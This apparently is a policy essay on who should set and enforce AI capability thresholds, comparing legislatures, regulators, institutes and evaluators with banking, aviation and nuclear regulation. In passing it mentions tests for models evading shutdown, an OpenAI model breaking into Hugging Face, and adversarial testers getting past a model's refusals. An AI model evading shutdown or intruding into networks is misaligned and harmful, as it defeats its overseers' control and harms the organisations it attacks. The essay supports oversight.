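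The state may now reverse that choice. On November 18, a report ordered by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

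SB 27, a bill introduced on December 7, would go further by delaying the use of new models in AI research and limiting the computing power developers use for that research. It could also limit how fast or how far capabilities grow, and the government would adjust those limits over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill because of the urgency, but says that a year ago the risk of poor implementation would have been a reason to oppose it.

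The record suggests that a bill this strict will struggle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one of the strict bills, in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and a later Illinois law broadly follow California's SB 53 in requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the three states has set a capability level at which a developer must stop. However, the political mood and the Governor's position have changed since the veto.

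### Should Congress decide instead?

*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress should act rather than the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. A federal threshold would also spare companies from following several state versions. The federal government may in any case try to block stricter state rules. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.

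Several federal plans were competing by December 2026, and none had become law:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, a bill with support from both parties in the House, would make leading developers give outside evaluators a place in their development process. OpenAI backs it, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. In August, a Democratic congressman was trying to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports.
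- **OpenAI's June blueprint** would write the state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. It would also make CAISI the government's main evaluator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).
- **Dario Amodei's November outline**, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

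Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency like the US aviation regulator, with the power to block AI releases from the agency's first day. Hassabis would start with a voluntary system, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei's version would be safer if a dangerous model arrived before the voluntary stage had ended, but it would give a new agency great power before anyone knew how reliable its tests were. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let existing companies shape the rules in their own favour. Anthropic could pay for compliance more easily than a newcomer could, but the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, so holding back rivals is probably not the plan's only aim.

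The greatest risk in a federal law is that Congress would copy California's weakness by writing 10²⁶ operations into the statute, and also ban state rules, so that states couldn't correct it. The figure might then stay in place for many years. Any bill that hasn't passed by January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats take control of both houses that month, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

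### International bodies

A model that can break into hospital networks endangers hospitals everywhere, and some of the strongest open-weight models come from China. A threshold that binds only American and European developers would miss those models and put the regulated companies at a disadvantage. Thresholds shared across countries would therefore be very valuable.

So far there are only plans for international talks, and none has produced a shared test or pass mark. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reports. In November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.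 The United States and China have announced a dialogue on AI and an incident-reporting channel. President Trump said in November that both sides wanted some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

Negotiations between rivals are slow, and each country would worry that the other was hiding its best models. Governments could make progress sooner by agreeing on how to measure an ability before they agree on what to do about it. American and Chinese institutes might run the same test for whether a model evades shutdown and report results in the same format, while each government kept its own rules. Shared tests of hacking ability would be harder to arrange, because sharing a cyber range also means sharing attack methods.

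Companies have proposed something similar. AI executives discussed an international standards forum with heads of government in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). OpenAI says it will argue for compatible ways to measure capabilities and decide when development should slow or stop.

### Private evaluators

Organisations such as METR and Irregular have some of the best testers in the field. They can check whether a company ran its tests properly, whether another team gets the same score and whether safeguards hold up under attack. They can even examine the speed of a company's research, as METR showed during its weeks inside Anthropic. But they normally work under confidentiality agreements, one release at a time, and the company decides what they see.

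Private evaluators would be a poor choice to set the threshold, because companies could hire the most lenient one. Suppose one evaluator flags a model that completes a cyber range once in ten attempts, and another flags it only after three completions. A developer whose model finished once would hire the second. If someone else sets the threshold, evaluators compete on how well they test, although a lenient one could still do little to elicit the model's abilities.

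Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies should test each other's models, according to Rubio-Licht. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn from a competitor's unreleased model, so someone neutral would have to check their findings.

California has begun to regulate this market. Under SB 813, the state will approve some auditors, with criteria due in May 2027, and a court can consider an audit if someone later sues the audited company over harm. A second law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix the problems they find.

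### How the candidates compare

The table shows how things stood in December 2026. It includes AI companies and the EU AI Office for comparison.

| Candidate | Access to models | Expertise | Legal force | Speed of changing a threshold | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI companies** | Full | High | Only where a law enforces their promises | Days or weeks | Low |
| **EU AI Office** | Can demand it | Good, but few staff | Strong | Months or more for the general rule | Separate from companies, not from politics |
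| **UK and US institutes** | Mostly by agreement | High | None | Could be weeks, but they only advise | No product to sell, but need companies' goodwill |
| **Planned industry body** | By agreement | Probably high | None announced | Perhaps quarterly | Doubtful without neutral funding |
| **US legislatures** | Mostly through company reports | Low without an agency | Strong if they use it | About a year in California, probably longer in Congress | Elected, but open to lobbying |
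| **International bodies** | None of their own | Borrowed from member states | None yet | Probably years | Depends on governments |
| **Private evaluators** | By contract | High at the best ones | None | Not their role | Depends on who pays and grants access |

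## How should the power be divided, and what would keep it independent?

No candidate is well suited to the whole role, so it helps to split it into five tasks and ask who should do each. The table uses hacking as an example.

| Task | Example | Who seems best placed |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing acceptable risk** | A model may add at most $1 billion of cyber damage a year | Legislature, or a regulator acting on its instructions |
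| **Designing tests** | Building a cyber range | Scientific institute |
| **Running tests** | Giving a model 50 attempts at the range | Company first, then an institute or accredited evaluator |
| **Setting the threshold** | One completion triggers stronger safeguards | Regulator, advised by the institute |
| **Enforcing it** | Delaying a release or imposing a fine | Regulator |

One body could do several of these tasks, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. It could act faster than five separate bodies, and the public would know whom to blame if a dangerous model got through. If the work were divided, the institute and the regulator could blame each other for a faulty threshold or test.

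Each separation of power should have a specific reason. Developers shouldn't choose the acceptable risk or the threshold, because they gain from leniency. Whoever chooses the acceptable risk should do so before seeing how a particular model scores.

### Can scientists measure while politicians decide?

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), he thought technologists in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. He saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts made that decision themselves.

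The argument for this rule is that the people exposed to the risk should have a say, and they can vote legislators out. Knowing how a model works doesn't make someone an authority on how many deaths a medical advance is worth. Legislators might accept more risk than most scientists would, and they have the right to do so.

In practice, the two jobs are hard to separate. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life. Experts who recommend a number don't impose it, but a legislature with little expertise may simply adopt it.

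Technical choices also contain judgements about risk. In the proposal for the EU by Hobbhahn and colleagues, changing the reference model cut the number of models above the threshold from nine to two. Even when legislators have set a clear limit, scientists still have to decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of added damage a year, and scientists produce these invented estimates:

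| Score on a cyber test | Best estimate of added damage | Damage with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |
| 45% | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 60% | $1 billion | $5 billion |

The threshold is 60% if scientists use the best estimate, but 30% if they want to be 95% sure of staying within the limit. Scientists can't tell from the data which is right, so legislators should specify the required confidence along with the limit. For choices that legislators can't foresee, such as which reference model to use, scientists could present several options and list the models each would cover. An accountable official would then choose one and explain why.

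### What experts said about who should decide

AIGI, an Oxford initiative, published a survey on thresholds in August 2025 with researchers from GovAI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In September and October 2024, they invited 379 experts, 268 of them from the OECD's own network. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished the survey. The participants came in fairly even numbers from universities, government, companies and civil society, and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

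| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement about governments and companies gave the example of governments setting outer bounds and companies setting their own thresholds, which resembles the EU's approach to risk tiers. On average, the experts were neutral about the statement.

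They were much more willing to let companies check whether a model had crossed a threshold (0.79), though they preferred accredited third parties for this job (1.28). The difference between these ratings and the ones in the table supports treating the tasks separately. The highest-rated statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds was rated nearly as high (1.54).

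Respondents from companies were less supportive of outside oversight than other respondents. On average, they gave a rating of 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. They were also roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while the others mildly supported it.

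The survey is good evidence that few experts wanted companies to decide alone, but weaker evidence for panels. A panel that includes everyone is easy to support when the question leaves out who gets the final vote. The survey also didn't distinguish between choosing an acceptable risk and turning it into a test score, and a panel might be much better at choosing the risk. The experts answered two years before a company rated one of its models Critical, so their views may have changed. AIGI also ran a public online consultation, but only 45 people took part.

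### Have insiders lowered the standard?

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argue that experts already have too much influence, a question that a survey of experts can't settle. Governments never agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, so AI companies and safety organisations set their own standards. Khlaaf and West consider these much weaker than the ones engineers have long applied to weapons and power stations. They focus on military AI, but warn that military standards often shape civilian ones.

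Safety integrity levels, an example of the older approach, specify how often a protective system may fail when it has to work. The lowest level allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, and the highest 0.001% to 0.01%. In OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of disallowed cyber requests, which would put its refusals in the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because the testers were trying to get around the safeguards and OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals. But few engineers would accept that failure rate for the main protection against a disaster.

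Khlaaf and West also object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". A safety case is traditionally a structured argument that a system, in a specific use, meets a limit set beforehand. A company that has never stated how much risk it accepts has no such limit to meet. They criticise general benchmarks for a similar reason, pointing out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and don't test whether vehicles in general are safe.

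A legislature could choose an acceptable accident rate for AI today by comparing AI with other risks. Starr took his limit from everyday risks, and American nuclear regulators compared their industry with coal power. The usual objection is that AI has no record of failures from which to derive such standards. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators could rely on data and well-understood ways for aircraft to fail, and Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about AI's short history. The lack of a record explains why nobody can state a model's actual accident rate with confidence, but it doesn't explain why companies should choose the acceptable one. Until risk estimates improve, the legislature would need to use capability thresholds as a stand-in for its limit.

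The objection is strongest when a model becomes part of a weapon or a power station. Strict standards already exist for those uses, and a good benchmark score should not exempt a model from them. But a limit on malfunctions doesn't cover misuse, because a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network has worked as the criminal intended. Capability thresholds add protection against misuse without replacing a stricter standard. Khlaaf and West called many capability risks speculative in April 2025, but that is harder to say about hacking now that an OpenAI model has broken into Hugging Face.

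One proposal is to create new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and courts to agree on how much risk is acceptable, though its proponents admit that this can take years or decades. Because that is too slow to be the only plan, a legislature could adopt a provisional limit with an expiry date while the debate continues.

### When banks measured their own risk

Banking shows what can happen when companies measure a risk that determines their own obligations. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, such as shareholders' money, which can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more capital. From 2007, international rules called Basel II let large banks in Germany estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, once supervisors had approved the models.

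In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the results in Germany, where banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. Two banks therefore sometimes lent to the same firm in the same year under different rules. Both estimated how likely the firm was to default, but the estimate affected how much capital a bank needed only if its loan was under the new system. Estimates for those loans were 22% to 29% lower than the other banks' estimates for the same firms. If the banks had used actual default rates for all loans under the new system, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

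The underestimates were largest where banks had most to gain. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The problem was worse for loans they issued after the reform, and they didn't simply lower a firm's estimate when its loan moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, since the models became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them. A supervisor would have struggled to catch this, because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

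In 2017, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, restricted the practice. Its *Finalising Basel III* explains that banks had an incentive to minimise their risk estimates, and that some kinds of risk could not be modelled reliably. The committee banned internal models for some purposes and set a floor for the rest. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total from a standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The committee planned to phase in the floor by 2027, twenty years after German banks began using their own models.

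In March 2026, American regulators proposed a stricter approach for the largest banks. They would stop using banks' models for credit and operational risk but keep them for market risk, without a floor, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*.

An AI regulator could copy the floor. A company could argue that its model is less dangerous than the standard test suggests, and perhaps earn lighter monitoring duties, but its own analysis could never remove the duty to protect the weights. The regulator could also copy a consistency check used on banks. When banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolios, their estimates varied more than seemed reasonable, according to Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements*. An AI regulator could give several companies the same test results and ask each whether the model had crossed a threshold.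 Large differences in their answers would reveal vague thresholds or biased judgement before any disaster.

The comparison is limited because AI catastrophes, unlike loan defaults, are too rare for researchers to check the estimates against them. If anything, that strengthens the case for standard tests, because the Basel Committee thought banks couldn't reliably model loans that rarely default. Another difference is that the capital a bank must hold rises gradually with risk, whereas an AI company's extra duties all begin when its model crosses a threshold. A small underestimate could therefore let the company avoid all of them.

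Banking also shows that even a well-established regulator can face strong pressure to be lenient, so moving a decision from companies to regulators doesn't end the companies' influence. In 2023, American regulators proposed much higher capital requirements. The plan failed because of opposition from Congress, the banks and Federal Reserve governors, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The 2026 proposals would cut required capital by billions of dollars, National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports. One of the regulators, the OCC (2026), says that a decade of experience showed how to improve the rules without reducing safety. That may be true, but the banks' opposition still helped defeat the stricter plan.

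### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators usually set a numerical limit and make companies show that they meet it. The American aviation limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, or about one every 20 years for aircraft that together fly 50 million hours a year. Manufacturers can't confirm such a low rate with test flights alone, so engineers calculate it from what they know about the parts.

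In Britain, nuclear operators whose risk lies between the "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" limits must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A similar rule could work well for AI models near a threshold, because companies would still have a reason to improve safeguards after meeting the minimum.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied these limits from other industries or countries, and that few systematically analyzed costs and benefits. The American nuclear regulator did consult the public, but the overall pattern doesn't match the broad democratic deliberation that Khlaaf and West describe. Copying is a reasonable way to get a provisional number, but it provides little democratic mandate.

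The scope of an AI limit is also harder to decide. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to people within 1 mile of a plant, and to the wider population within 50 miles. A model can contribute to harm anywhere, and unlike a faulty aircraft part, it has attackers looking for its weaknesses. For the time period, Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months, but note that this would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

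A limit on each model's risk could also allow the total risk to grow as the number of models increases. If 20 models each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the combined chance would be about one in 500. Legislators should therefore set a limit on the total risk and let the regulator divide it among the models. American space regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches, and replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

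### Funding, appointments and conflicts of interest

Whoever designs the tests and sets the thresholds needs money that companies can't withdraw. Even evaluators that refuse payment may depend on companies in other ways. METR, which gives technical help to the EU AI Office, has received model access and free usage from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has still criticised Anthropic's evidence, but an evaluator with less secure support might be less willing to publish criticism.

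A compulsory levy would be safer. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with annual sales of $20 billion would pay $20 million. The law should fix the rate, and the amount should not depend on how many models pass.

The people who set thresholds should have long, overlapping terms, and politicians should be able to dismiss them only for misconduct. Otherwise a minister could replace them after an unwelcome decision. The people who decide how much risk is acceptable should remain answerable to voters. But job security won't guarantee strict decisions. Federal Reserve governors have 14-year terms, and some still opposed the 2023 proposal to raise bank capital requirements.

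Members shouldn't own shares in AI companies and should stay out of decisions about a recent employer. They should also have to wait before taking a job at a company they have regulated, since the hope of such a job could influence them. A total ban on people from industry would go too far, because it would exclude many of the best evaluators.

### Access, published reasons and appeals

A regulator needs to see a company's evidence as well as its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared privately with METR, including an internal review of the risk report, some results from monitoring how fast AI research was accelerating, the questions from a staff survey, and five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic shared this material voluntarily, but a regulator should have a legal right to see such material and to test models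 that a company uses only internally.

The regulator should publish its reasons too. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 on September 30, 2026, to seek comments every year on the models and scenarios in its stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope in a severe downturn. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes would improve transparency and public accountability. But a company that knows a test in detail can prepare for it, so an AI regulator could invite comments on its scoring method and reference model while keeping the test questions secret.

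Companies should be able to appeal a result, ideally by having a second laboratory repeat the test within a few weeks. The extra safeguards should apply during the appeal so that companies can't use appeals to delay them. Courts could check whether the regulator followed the law and gave adequate reasons, but they shouldn't rescore the benchmark.

If only companies could appeal, their appeals would push thresholds upward, because a developer would never complain that the regulator had been too lenient. Independent researchers or an official public advocate should therefore be able to challenge a decision to classify a model as below the threshold.

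### Should relaxing a threshold be harder than tightening it?

Under one possible rule, a simple majority of the regulator's board could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would expire after six months unless the board confirmed it in a full review. Relaxing a threshold would require a two-thirds majority, published evidence that the danger had fallen, and two months for outsiders to respond.

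Tightening and relaxing a threshold should be treated differently, mainly because some mistakes are permanent. A regulator that is too strict can allow a model's release later, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Companies also have far more money to lobby for relaxing thresholds than the public has to oppose it.

However, the two-thirds rule could keep an early mistake in force for years. A threshold that wrongly restricts a biology model could hold back medical research, and patients harmed by the delay may never know about it. The rule should therefore not apply when the board is correcting a measurement error, such as a test that overstated models' abilities because the answers had leaked. An outside laboratory should have to confirm the error first, so that the board can't present a looser standard as a correction.
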